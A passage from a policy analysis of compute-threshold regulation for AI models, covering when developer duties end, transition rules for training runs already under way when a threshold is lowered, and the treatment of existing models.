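A regulator that only wants to follow the frontier could drop the second condition, but it would then rely on other laws or society's defences to deal with the older models.

A developer's duties for a model need not all end at the same time. Once the model is far behind the most capable ones, the developer could stop the regular risk assessments but still report serious incidents. Protecting the model against theft makes sense as long as someone could use a stolen copy to do harm, unless the developer has already published the weights.

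### Models in training and on the market

Raising a threshold needs little transition, since it only removes duties. Lowering it can impose new duties on a developer halfway through a training run. The simplest protection is to apply the old threshold to runs that began before the regulator announced the change. The rule then needs to define when a run begins, so that developers can't avoid the new threshold by claiming an earlier start date.

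Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer learns more about a model's final compute, from planning the data centre up to a year ahead to finishing the run. They favour notification when the developer commits its chips and settles the configuration, between a few days and two weeks before training. This is also a good date for transition rules, because records of the number and type of chips assigned, the expected efficiency and the planned length of the run are hard to invent later.

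The exemption should end after about six months, the upper end of how long a training run usually takes. Otherwise a developer could keep training an exempt model indefinitely. Some companies may already be moving towards updating their models continuously, so that training has no clear start or finish. For these models, the regulator could exempt only the compute used before the announcement and count any later compute towards the new threshold.

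Lowering the threshold could bring many existing models under the rule at once. Exempting them by development date would also exempt an older model with the same capabilities that worried the regulator in newer ones. It would be better to give existing models a longer deadline, start with those that have the most users or the strongest test results, and exempt the rest after a short check.
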